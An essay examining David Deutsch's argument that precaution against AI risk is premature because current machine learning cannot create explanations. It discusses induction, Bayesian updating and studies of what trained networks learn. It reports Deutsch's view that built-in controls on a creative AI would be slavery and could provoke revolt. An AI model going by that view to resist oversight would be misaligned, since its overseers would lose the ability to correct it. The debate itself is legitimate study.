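# The claim that precaution about AI is premature because machines still lack creativity

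## The claim, its authors and the ideas it rests on

Critical rationalism is the philosophy of Karl Popper (1902–1994), who held that knowledge grows when people guess at the answer to a problem and then criticise their guesses, and that nobody ever derives a theory from data. Drawing on this philosophy, some of his present-day followers argue that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, that no existing machine has this ability, and that nobody yet knows how to build one that would. They infer that present AI cannot be dangerous in the way a hostile person can, and that precautions against "rogue" AI guard against something that does not exist. The best-known proponent is David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computation.

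The argument opposes precaution, meaning restraint or preparation against agentic risk before anyone has established the danger. Agentic risk is danger from what an AI system itself pursues, rather than from misuse by people or simple malfunction. Pauses in development, limits on training, required tests and dedicated safety research count as precaution when agentic risk is the reason for them. Crash standards for driverless cars and laws against using chatbots to design viruses do not count.

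### The argument in four steps

Deutsch has made the argument in parts, across about fifteen years of books, essays and interviews, and has never set it out as a numbered proof. The parts are put in order below.

1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations.
2. Present machine learning lacks this ability and will not gain it by growing. Building it will take a new theory of creativity.
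3. A system without creativity has no ends of its own, so present AI carries only the ordinary hazards of a tool.
4. Nobody can usefully guard against a technology whose workings nobody knows, so precaution is premature.

Step 3 is a reply to people who worry about today's systems, and step 4 to those who accept step 3 but worry about later systems. Together they make the argument stronger than the usual complaint that AI is overhyped, because they leave no period in which precaution would make sense. On this account, there is nothing to fear before the breakthrough, and nobody can study the danger until the breakthrough has come. Deutsch argues for the first two steps at length in print, but the fourth rests largely on a comparison he made in conversation between research on AGI safety and research on starship safety.

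### Explanation, creativity and persons

Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of why something is so. A farmer with a good almanac can predict when the frosts will end without knowing why winter comes, because the almanac gives an accurate rule but no explanation. Deutsch (2009), in *A new way to explain explanation*, a talk at the TEDGlobal conference, used the seasons as an example of explanatory knowledge. The Earth goes round the Sun with its axis tilted in a constant direction, so the northern half leans towards the Sun in one part of the year and away from it in the other. According to Video Highlight's summary of the talk, *David Deutsch*, the same tilt explains the Sun's height in the sky at different times of year and predicts that the seasons of the two hemispheres will be out of phase. Deutsch said at the start of the talk that people have always wanted to explain what they see by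 things they do not see. It is difficult to tell a good explanation of that kind from a bad one.

Deutsch's test of an explanation is whether it is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling what it explains. The tilt of the Earth's axis passes as an explanation of the seasons, because there would be no seasons if the axis were upright. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves for her daughter fails, because another god, or anger instead of grief, would account for the cold just as well. In a radio interview with KERA (2011), Deutsch extended the test beyond science to art, morality and political philosophy.

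Popper held that people arrive at explanations through conjecture and criticism. A person meets a problem, guesses at an explanation, looks for errors in the guess by argument or experiment, and then keeps, revises or drops it. Observation helps catch errors but does not supply the theory, a point central to Popper's case against induction. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), finds the same process even in learning to light a fire. A learner who watches someone cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for, and has to be able to correct those guesses, since most first guesses are wrong. On his account, children learn language this way too, and anything that thinks, biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way.

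In this debate, creativity means the ability to create new explanatory knowledge, and producing something new is not enough. The distinction came up in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, cited a poem about electrons he had seen on Deutsch's website as evidence that ChatGPT was "pretty creative". Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. Pinker was using the word in its ordinary sense, which is legitimate, but a reader who applies that sense to steps 1 and 2 will find them absurd because of a misunderstanding about the word.

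A universal explainer is a being that can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Deutsch thinks humans are universal explainers, and he bases this on the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. As far as the known laws of physics go, it can also simulate any physical object in as much detail as one likes. Brains are physical objects, so some program must be able to do what a brain does. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), he concludes from this that artificial general intelligence must be possible, despite the record of failure. The same reasoning implies that, if all thinking is computation, human brains can think whatever an artificial mind can think, given enough speed and memory. Deutsch expects technology to even out any differences in these. On this view, no mind could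 be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond insects.

The second half of that reasoning is weaker. A universal computer can run every program, but it does not come with the programs, and Deutsch himself stressed to Pinker that such a machine starts with almost no knowledge built in. One literacy survey found that more than a fifth of Americans cannot manage tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Such cases mean that the claim is of little use for predicting what a particular mind will manage, though they do not refute it as a claim about what is possible in principle, given time, interest and help.

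Deutsch holds that a universal explainer is a person. In his view, the ability to create new explanations is the one feature that sets people apart morally and intellectually, and requiring a person to contain the right percentage of carbon as well would be a form of racism. He concludes that an artificial mind with that ability would have rights. Taking away the computer it runs on would be murder or false imprisonment, according to the Oxford Martin School essay, and forcing it to work would be slavery.

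Deutsch thinks such minds could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", as he wrote in 2019. When he talked to Pinker, he named a slave revolt as the most plausible cause of an AI catastrophe. His remedy is upbringing, rights and membership of an open society. He estimates that this already works so well that at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to everyone else. On this view, controls built into the mind would help cause the revolt they were meant to prevent.

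### Two senses of AGI

People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two senses. For Deutsch, an AGI is a program that is a universal explainer and therefore a person. In the AI industry, the term means a system that does most human cognitive work at least as well as people, whatever goes on inside it. Colwell (2025) confuses the two in *David Deutsch*, an interview for *The Spectator*. The interview quotes Deutsch as saying that the AI community is nowhere near achieving AGI, but inserts a bracketed definition much like the industry's into the quotation.

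The industry defines AGI by performance and Deutsch defines it by the process behind the performance, so a system could meet one definition without meeting the other. A program with the mind of a curious six-year-old would be a person by Deutsch's criterion but no use in an office, while a system that did every office job without creating explanations would meet the industry's definition but not be a person by Deutsch's. Deutsch accepts this. In Sana's 2025 podcast episode *The beginning of infinity*, he said that an AGI might fail Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, and that something other than an AGI might pass it.

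Step 2 therefore means different things to different people. Deutsch holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that as a computer program AI is the opposite of AGI, according to the summary of a talk he gave at Cambridge (Deutsch and Siskin, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*). Many people in the field also think that something is missing, but in a milder sense. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that one or two more big breakthroughs were probably necessary, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. But he was sure that large models of the present kind would be a key component of the final system.

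Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is closer to Deutsch's view of machine intelligence but disagrees with him about precaution. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, Russell rejects the idea that larger models and more computing power will yield real intelligence. He also wants developers to show that a product is safe before they release it, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. A person can therefore believe most of step 2 and still reject step 4.

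### How a language model is made and used

The machine learning at issue is mostly the kind behind language models such as ChatGPT. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous quantity of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers a little each time to make the correct continuation more probable. In the next stage, called post-training, its makers train it partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning on scored tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and a checker compares the answer with the known one or runs the program the model has written, or a person grades the reply. The training then makes attempts like the successful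 ones more likely. In the interview with Kantrowitz, Hassabis lists "thinking" alongside these two stages, which means having the model write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Engineers turn the finished model into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run code, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then reads the result and writes the next command, until the task is finished or something stops it.

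Training of this kind always works towards a fixed objective, a measure of success set from outside. Deutsch considers this decisive, and his favourite example is chess. He writes that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design of 1948 has come from restricting the program more tightly to lines of play likely to reach the goal. An AGI in his sense could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, give up a winning position for a more interesting one, or invent another game. He calls the ordinary computer program a Totally Obedient Moron, borrowing an old teaching acronym, and contrasts it with a Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application.

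Step 3 is based on this contrast. When a person looks for an explanation, the aims of the search are themselves ideas, which the person can criticize and change along the way. A chess program has the goal its designers gave it and cannot consider any other.

Deutsch gave Pinker another argument that creativity and obedience are incompatible. Nobody in 1900 who wanted abundant electricity could have known that uranium could supply it, and a machine prevented from thinking about uranium would never have discovered nuclear power. Pinker granted that a problem-solver needs unrestricted knowledge but asked why its goals could not stay fixed, as a thermostat's do. Deutsch answered that a creative system always faces conflicting goals. It must decide whether to pursue steam or solar energy, for example, and to do that it needs values it can change. This reply applies only to creative systems and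 leaves open how much harm an uncreative one might do in pursuit of a goal it cannot change.

The chess program also fits Deutsch's argument better than a language model does. A language model's training objective is as fixed as checkmate, but the model can write about roughly as many subjects as the text it learned from covers, and nobody improved it by restricting it to a few promising topics. Deutsch published the chess passage three years before ChatGPT appeared and has since applied the same verdict to language models. That verdict now has to rest more on his claim about creativity, because the idea of a program improving by narrowing its search fits language models less well.

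### From *The Beginning of Infinity* to the present

The general theory comes from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which tries to explain the conditions under which progress can and cannot happen. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2011), Deutsch writes that progress has no necessary end but does have a necessary beginning. He identifies that beginning as the search for good explanations.

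A year later he applied the theory to AI in *Creative blocks*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*. The Oxford Martin School text is his own abridgement of it. He wrote that the field of AGI had made no progress in its six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He saw the obstacle as philosophical, and compared researchers who thought of a mind as a device for turning experiences and rewards into ideas to doctors trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. The full essay had a mixed reception in a thread on LessWrong, a forum where many readers take Bayesian probability as their model of good reasoning. The opening post called his attack on Bayesianism as an explanation of intelligence valid but his remarks on induction confusing.

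In the 2012 essay, Deutsch also makes a concession that his followers quote less often. He reasoned that since humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore found it plausible that a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough, though "it will have to be one of the best ideas ever". That idea might arrive next week or in a century. His later statements that AGI is far off are guesses that go beyond his theory, and he tends to say so.

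The 2019 essay, written for John Brockman's collection *Possible Minds*, added the chess argument and the case for raising artificial minds the way people raise children. The dialogue with Pinker apparently dates from the end of 2023, since Pinker mentions a betting market on whether Harvard's president would have to resign by the end of the year. ChatGPT was a year old by then, and Walker asked whether there were too few AGI safety researchers, at an estimated one for every 300 people working on AI or machine learning. Deutsch answered with the starship comparison. Pinker reached much the same practical conclusion for different reasons, since he thinks the concept of AGI is incoherent and would rather have specialised tools.

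Others have adopted the view. Brett Hall, who has spent years explaining Deutsch's books to the public, interviewed him with the investor Naval Ravikant for Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, which opens with the thesis that proving anything about AGI is inherently impossible. Hall has since made a long series of videos against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems outgrow human control within a few years. In them he uses an argument from Popper that gives step 4 its best support: anyone who could predict the content of a future discovery would already have made it, so nobody can forecast what machines built on that discovery will be like. At least one person in effective altruism, a movement in which many people rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity, has also come to hold the view.

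Deutsch's position has hardly changed as the machines have improved. He told Colwell in December 2025 that large language models are not the way to AGI, and compared people who see human thinking in them to people who anthropomorphise their pets. When Sana asked him what a sign of AGI would look like, he said it would be a book or paper with an explanatory theory of what general intelligence is, not something in the machine.

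Deutsch gave a different answer to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence. That evidence would come from the machine itself, which is hard to reconcile with his other answer. In another podcast, Audible's undated *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, the host questions him about his belief that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans.

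Deutsch does not oppose present AI. He thinks he writes perhaps twice as fast with language models, and told Sana that they are going in "a great direction", though one almost opposite to AGI's. He told Pinker that he did not want to lose ChatGPT just because somebody thinks it is going to kill us.

He also accepts ordinary product safety standards for it. A society may reasonably demand that driverless cars kill ten or a hundred times fewer people than human drivers do, or object to a particularly horrible kind of accident even if fewer people die overall. Once political debate has settled the standard, engineers can build to it. He does not reject every restraint on research either. When Walker asked him for a technology that it might be right to halt, Deutsch said that experiments that make viruses more dangerous could in some circumstances justify a moratorium, though he expected bad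 actors to ignore it.

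## Why learning from data is said to fall short of explanation

According to step 2, current machine learning cannot create explanations, and scaling it up will not change that. Deutsch and his followers give three reasons. First, training extracts patterns from data, and patterns do not yield a theory. Second, the statistics behind training can only shift confidence among ideas that somebody has already supplied. Third, the finished model only recombines what people wrote.

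### No set of observations implies a theory

Induction means reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. If all swans are white, the next swan must be white, so a single black swan refutes the rule. But a thousand white swans do not prove it. Europeans who had seen only white swans were wrong to assume that all swans were white, because Australia has black ones. In the eighteenth century, David Hume pointed out this gap in induction. Popper responded that science can do without induction because it starts from guesses.

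Another difficulty is that a learner must choose a generalisation before anyone can ask whether inferring it is valid. In *Machine Guessing*, the Warwick philosopher David Miller points out that there are any number of ways to generalise from one experience. A child who burns a hand on a stove one Tuesday might learn to avoid stoves, shiny things, kitchens or Tuesdays. The burn is consistent with all of these lessons, so the child must already have some idea of which features matter. Miller concludes that experience never suggests general hypotheses and can only exclude them.

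In *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, Velthoven and Marcus (2024) apply this reasoning to machine learning. Their example is a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. If the dogs in its training pictures nearly always sit on grass, the program ends up treating every picture with a green background as a picture of a dog. Similarly, if the confirmed cases used to train a diagnostic program come from academic hospitals with the best scanners, the program may treat an advanced scanner as a sign of disease. Velthoven and Marcus conclude that such systems are instruments, and that people remain the only known source of new explanations. They apply the same conclusion to language models, because training rewards those models for output that resembles the training data.

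They also claim that people learn what a dog is from explanations rather than from thousands of pictures. Toddlers recognise dogs long before they can explain anything aloud, but Deutsch counts unspoken guesses as explanations, so this does not refute the claim. Such a broad definition makes the claim hard to test.

Machine learning is commonly described as induction outside Popper's circle too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it "in essence, automated induction" and adds that practical success has not removed the philosophical problem. But the problem of induction applies to people as much as to machines. No collection of astronomical records implied general relativity either. On Popper's account, Einstein guessed it, and it is logically possible for a machine to guess too. Vaden Masrani, a critical rationalist who works in machine learning, stresses in *An exchange with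 Bruce Nielson* that the problem of induction limits only what evidence entails. Anyone may still conjecture a general law after seeing the evidence. The argument therefore counts against machines only if training contains nothing like a guess.

Popper himself believed that a certain kind of induction machine was possible. In a passage that Masrani quotes, he imagined steel and copper balls rolling past a detector in a sequence that someone had arranged to follow laws, such as steel balls always coming in threes. A machine with the right sensors and counters could form hypotheses about the sequence, test them and discard the bad ones. Popper insisted that the machine would succeed only because its builders had arranged its world and adjusted it to the kind of law it would meet. It could not find out by induction whether induction would work there. Masrani thinks machine learning succeeds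 for the same reason, since engineers choose datasets in which induction works.

Popper's followers have disagreed about whether machine learning undermines his rejection of induction. John Allen wrote in the journal *BioEssays* that "There is no induction machine" and that looking for one would waste resources. Gillies, a philosopher who began as a graduate student in Popper's department, replied to him in *Popper and computer induction* (2001). According to Miller, Gillies holds that the successes of artificial intelligence cast doubt on the Popperian dismissal of induction. Miller rejects this. He argues that the rules a learning machine follows are themselves guesses somebody made about what would suit the task, so the machine is fine engineering, but we learn nothing about scientific method from it.

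### Training as variation and selection

In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) give the best reply, accepting Popper's theory of knowledge and arguing that machine learning already fits it. They start from Donald Campbell, who generalised Popper's account into a theory that all knowledge grows by variation and selection. Campbell's simplest case is a paramecium, a single-celled organism, that bumps into an obstacle, tries one direction after another until it finds a clear one, and then keeps going that way. This counts as variation and selection even though nothing is reproduced or inherited.

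Nielson and Elton find the same pattern in how a neural network is trained. The network's adjustable numbers start at random values. Gradient descent measures how wrong the network's predictions are, calculates which small changes to the numbers would reduce the error, makes those changes and measures again. Engineers also repeat the whole process with different settings and keep the best ones. On this reading, the starting network is arbitrary and the data determine which changes are kept, so nobody derives anything from the data. This is close to the role that Miller allows experience.

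The weak point is the word "variation". Mutations in biology are blind to what the organism needs, while the slope shows which direction is an improvement before the step is taken. Campbell wrote of blind variation, and Nielson and Elton dropped "blind" so that a method may generate its variants in any way. In *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, Masrani objected that almost every algorithm in the standard textbook then qualifies, including ones that the paper had offered as exceptions. He also complained that the paper defines the creation of knowledge as whatever this process produces, so the process succeeds by definition. Nielson answered that he had meant to test Campbell's theory and thought it false. His counterexample was linear regression, which can find the best straight line through a set of points in a single calculation, with no trials. Elton accepted Masrani's criticisms and granted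 that deep learning is at least inductive in the sense that it fits patterns.

A more modest link between Popper and machine learning has better support. *Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) draws it from learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule that fits old cases will also fit new ones. A good fit is a reason to expect success on further cases from the same source if the rule comes from a family that excludes most patterns in advance, but not if the family is so flexible that some member would fit any data. The paper concludes that learning theory supports Popper's intuitions about falsifiability, though it notes that its definition does not exactly match his. This helps explain why trained systems predict well, but it leaves open whether they can explain anything.

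### What a test of prediction selects for

Selection keeps whatever passes the test, and in pre-training the test is how accurately the model predicts the next fragment of text. An almanac and a theory of the Earth's tilt could both pass a test on the dates of frost, but scientists apply other tests as well. Miller accepts that science resembles evolution, except that people use reason when they select, so they can reject a theory because it contradicts another one or fails to address the problem. Deutsch goes further and holds, with Popper, that there is no criterion of truth. Because he also thinks that a thinker must be free to change its aims, he expects that anyone who builds an AGI in his sense will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

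However, a test can favour explanation even when explanation is not one of its criteria. Evolution selects organisms only for leaving descendants, yet it produced people, who can explain things. Training programs to predict might also favour explanation if the cases vary enough. An almanac is enough to predict frosts on one farm, but a program that had to predict them on any planet, whatever its tilt and orbit, would do better if it included some astronomy. So it matters whether trained networks form internal models of whatever generates their data, and researchers have begun to test this directly.

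Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet, which should have been easy if it had stored anything like Newton's law of gravity. The forces it predicted did not follow that law. The researchers concluded that the network had learned shortcuts that worked for the original task but did not carry over to the new one.

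Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, obtained a different result by changing the conditions. When they represented positions as continuous quantities and trained their network on slightly noisy inputs, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the most recent part of each orbit, it formed internal quantities that corresponded to Newton's forces. Training a network to reduce prediction error can therefore lead it to something like a law of nature. But the restriction to recent data came from people who already knew that a planet's present state is enough to determine its next one, and it is the sort of adjustment that Popper described in his induction machine.

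*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues that some knowledge lies beyond observation, however good the predictor is. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Statisticians write do(X=x) for setting a quantity to a value rather than observing it there, and observational records alone do not determine what would happen if it were set. Somebody has to conjecture which action counts as setting X and what stays the same when it happens. The argument is sound for a system that only observes. It is weaker for a language model, whose training text is full of reports of experiments, and weaker still for an agent that can run code and see the result. Even so, a system with a correct internal model would not meet Deutsch's standard unless it could also criticise and replace that model.

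### Choosing among ideas already listed

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising degrees of confidence in light of evidence. The reasoner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called the prior. When evidence arrives, the reasoner multiplies each prior by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the new probabilities, called the posteriors. In symbols, P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). Deutsch objects that this rule can fine-tune guesses or choose among them but cannot produce a new one.

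Mercury's orbit is a good test of the objection. The point at which the planet comes closest to the Sun advances about 43 arcseconds more per century than Newton's theory allows (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury, and colleagues took him seriously because he had helped discover Neptune by the same reasoning. A Bayesian astronomer of that time might consider three hypotheses: an unseen planet, a Sun slightly flattened at the poles, and an error in the observations. A search then fails to find the planet. This result is unlikely if the planet exists, but far from certain even if it doesn't, because observers sometimes mistook sunspots for a planet. All the probabilities here are invented for illustration.

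| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a failed search | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen planet | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Flattened Sun | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Observational error | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The products sum to 0.26, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. The astronomer has responded sensibly to the evidence and now favours the flattened Sun. The true explanation was general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. It was not on the list, so its prior was zero. Further searches would change the other three probabilities but not this one, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

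The astronomer could try to fix this by adding a line for "something nobody has thought of". Suppose the astronomer takes 0.1 from the unseen planet's probability and assumes a 0.5 chance that the search would fail if the new line were true. After a failed search, the new line's probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.17. The rise is a useful warning that the list may be incomplete, but it does not identify the missing theory. The 0.5 is also arbitrary, because a theory that nobody has stated makes no predictions.

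Popper and Miller argued in 1983 that evidence cannot give a hypothesis any inductive support, even when it raises the hypothesis's probability. Let h be the flattened Sun and e the failed search. Then h is logically equivalent to two claims taken together, "h or e" and "h or not e". The failed search makes "h or e" certain, so its probability rises from 0.41 to 1. Popper and Miller regard "h or not e" as the part of h that goes beyond the evidence, and its probability falls from 0.89 to 0.58. In general, the probability of this part changes by −(1 − P(h|e)) × (1 − P(e)), which can never be positive. On their view, h became more probable only because part of it follows from what the astronomer has just seen. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* summarizes the argument by describing apparent support as either deduction or a reshuffling of confidence among possibilities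 that somebody has already specified. The arithmetic is correct, but critics deny that "h or not e" captures what a hypothesis adds to the evidence, and the result is much less striking without that step.

*misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism* reports, in a somewhat exasperated tone, that Deutsch also rejects assigning probabilities to theories. Popper's reason for this was that a theory that rules out a great deal has more ways of being wrong, so it is less probable than a vague one. A scientist who wanted only high probability would settle for "something makes Mercury's orbit drift", which is almost certain but explains nothing, and would never propose a theory like general relativity.

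### Listing every hypothesis at the start

In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised a scheme that gives every computable hypothesis a starting probability above zero. *misc raw responses* holds that this scheme answers many of Deutsch's objections. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on *Creative blocks* complained that Deutsch had spent half his essay on induction without mentioning Solomonoff.

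In its simplest form, the scheme treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. The scheme discards every program whose output disagrees with the observations and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. A computer can calculate Mercury's position from Einstein's equations, so a program that does this is among the hypotheses from the start, with a weight above zero.

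The scheme also guarantees a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose a program L bits long generates the data, a string of zeros and ones. That program never drops out, so a weight of at least 2⁻ᴸ always remains. Each wrong vote removes at least half the surviving weight, because the programs that backed the wrong answer drop out. If programs are written in a suitable way, the total weight starts at no more than 1, so after m mistakes at most 2⁻ᵐ is left, and m cannot be larger than L. If a program of a thousand bits generates the data, the scheme will make at most a thousand mistakes, however long it runs. The guarantee does not cover when the mistakes happen. *Falsifiable implies Learnable* points out that the error rate on the first billion cases is no guide to the rate on the next billion, and a user who does not know L cannot tell when the mistakes are over.

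Nobody can calculate the scheme's weights exactly, because some programs never finish and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Limiting each program to a fixed running time removes that obstacle, but there are still about 10³⁰¹ programs of a thousand bits, which is too many to run when the observable universe has only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Any version of Solomonoff's scheme that fits on a real computer must leave out most programs and add new theories when somebody thinks of them. The reasoner must then choose a prior for a theory after seeing the data, and the data that prompted the theory can no longer count in its favour. By 1915 astronomers had known about Mercury's drift for more than fifty years, so the drift already had a probability of 1 and updating on it would change nothing. Nielson and Elton call this "problem of old evidence" one of two fatal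 objections to the scheme. The other is that the prior may still leave out the truth. For example, the scheme is not computable, so its list of possible worlds excludes any that contain another reasoner of the same kind. The choice of programming language matters too, because a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits the philosopher Hilary Putnam with showing that every formal system of confirmation depends on choices of this sort.

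Deutsch also objects that Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs that predict, and a program can predict well without explaining. This objection would hold even with unlimited computing power. For example, a program could use Newton's theory with an added correction of 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury alone. It would fit Mercury's drift and might well be shorter than a program based on general relativity, in which case it would carry more weight until other data, such as the bending of starlight near the Sun, ruled it out. It is also very easy to vary, because a different drift would only have required a different number. Enough varied data would rule out such patched programs, so the scheme does tend towards theories with wide scope. But it gives an explanation no more weight than an equally short and equally accurate rule.

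The claim that Bayesian reasoning can never reach an unlisted idea is therefore false in principle. In practice, a reasoner must still find the few hypotheses worth considering among an unmanageable number, a problem close to what Deutsch means by creativity.

This dispute does not apply neatly to language models, because they contain no list of theories. A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability above zero, so any sentence, including the statement of a theory nobody has thought of, has some chance of appearing. The same is true of a machine that types at random, so this proves little by itself. The Mercury calculation does not help answer the questions that matter more, which are how far training has raised the chance of good new ideas over bad ones and whether anything in the system can tell them apart.

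### Recombination and leaps

Many people make a simpler complaint, that a language model only rearranges what it has read. People have said the same about human creativity. In an interview with Deutsch, Naval quoted a remark he attributed to Steve Jobs, that creativity is just mixing things together. Deutsch replied that only the word "just" was false. People consist of atoms, with no magic ingredient, yet nobody can explain the Manhattan skyline without mentioning creativity. Nobody could put an architect under a microscope and find the moment when the creative step took place. But if all ideas were mere rearrangements of earlier ones, the skyscraper would already have existed when our ancestors were banging rocks together.

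Deutsch's biological example is the pterodactyl. Each small change in the DNA of its ancestors was unremarkable, but variation and selection produced the ability to fly, which was nowhere in those ancestors. (Deutsch describes the ancestors as dinosaurs. Pterodactyls belonged to a separate but related group of reptiles, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

This is a good answer to people who belittle human creativity, but it also weakens the charge against machines. If a series of unremarkable steps can add up to something new, the fact that a model picks each word according to patterns in old text doesn't show that it creates nothing. Velthoven and Marcus contrast generative models with Einstein, whose theory did away with the force of gravity, and with Picasso, whose paintings were not mixtures of earlier art. But general relativity also drew on many earlier ideas. Riemann had worked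 out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and Minkowski had joined space and time in 1908. Einstein used these ideas in a new way to solve a problem about gravity. Whether a machine's output is new in that way depends on what the output does, so a description of how the machine was trained cannot settle it.

In the same interview, Deutsch makes a stronger claim about how explanation differs from evolution. Evolution can improve things only in small steps, and the organism must survive each one. Wings, for example, can evolve only from limbs that could gradually become wings. An engineer can ask whether an aeroplane's tail should be a single piece, and a colleague can criticise the idea without anyone having to build and crash a series of intermediate aircraft. Deutsch's favourite example is deflecting asteroids. Dangerous asteroids arrive so rarely that a slightly better defence would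 give no organism an advantage in the meantime, so evolution will never produce one. People can develop a defence because they can explain what an asteroid is and what would happen if it hit.

Thinking and biological evolution do differ in this way, but language models do not clearly resemble evolution here. Their training does proceed by small steps. In use, however, a model can propose the one-piece tail in a sentence as easily as the engineer can, and when it writes out its reasoning, it can go through several unworkable designs without any of them having to fly. A model's ability to describe how to deflect an asteroid is weak evidence, since people had already made that leap and written about it. A fair test would need a leap that nobody had made, and the mathematical discoveries that AI systems have made are better candidates.

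Something like the asteroid problem does affect the reinforcement learning described earlier, in which training makes successful attempts more likely. If a model fails at a problem on every attempt, and the checker gives no credit for coming close, training has no better attempt to strengthen. A person who is stuck can invent an easier problem or question the way the task was set. Engineers can supply easier problems or partial credit, and a system that supplied its own would need less of their help. On this view, the ability to cross gaps comes in degrees, and people are a long way ahead in some fields and less so in others. Deutsch disagrees. He told Naval that to be universal means being able to get to any idea and criticise it, which leaves no room for halfway cases. That is a claim about what people can do in principle, and it rests on his theory of universality, because the comparison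 with evolution does not establish it.

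## Whether creativity must be understood before it can be built

Step 2 contains a claim about the future and one about present machines. Deutsch holds that nobody will build an artificial mind until somebody has worked out how people create explanations. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he says that without Popper's theory of knowledge nobody can even begin to guess what such a program would have to do. If he is right, larger models and faster chips bring an artificial mind no closer. Otherwise, somebody could build a creative machine by trial and error and learn only afterwards how it works.

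### A program that nobody knows how to write

Deutsch starts from computational universality, the argument that a universal computer can simulate a brain and that some program must therefore be an AGI in his sense. His work in the 1980s linked this argument to physics. He says he proved that, if quantum theory is true, a universal computer can perform any computation that any physical object can. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, he told Pinker that an ordinary computer behaves exactly like a universal one until it runs out of memory or breaks.

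Proving that a program exists does not help anyone write it, as Pinker and Deutsch agreed. Deutsch doesn't think AGI requires bigger computers, and has remarked that one might run on his own computer.

People who expect AGI soon sometimes overlook the same gap. A theorem guarantees that, for any function in a very wide class, some neural network approximates it as closely as desired. Enthusiasts infer that networks must be able to do whatever brains do. The machine learning researcher Ben Chugg answers that the network may have to be exponentially large, in a podcast discussion quoted in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a blog post by a writer sympathetic to Deutsch. The theorem also doesn't show what the networks that companies are building can do.

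In the full version of his 2012 essay, which commenters discuss in the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch argues that we can't find a creative program just by testing candidates' outputs. A customer who wants a program to convert temperatures can list the correct output for each input, and any program that matches the list will do. But if the customer wants a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, they would have to create the acceptable explanations before they could list them. Deutsch concludes that only a program with the right inner workings would meet the request. He also rejects evolutionary algorithms, which vary a population of programs and keep the best, because any judge of general intelligence would already need to have it.

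One commenter objected that a program could generate hypotheses at random and check them against astronomical data. Another replied that this was like proposing a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. Checking against data would also let through formulas that fit the observations but explain nothing.

But recognising a good explanation is easier than creating one. Most of the physicists who accepted general relativity could not have devised it. Human judges are also available in large numbers, and Deutsch considered in 2019 whether a program might improve its thinking by conversing with people across the internet. He objected that this assumes a program is closer to being a person the longer it keeps the judges unsure, and he saw no reason to expect that.

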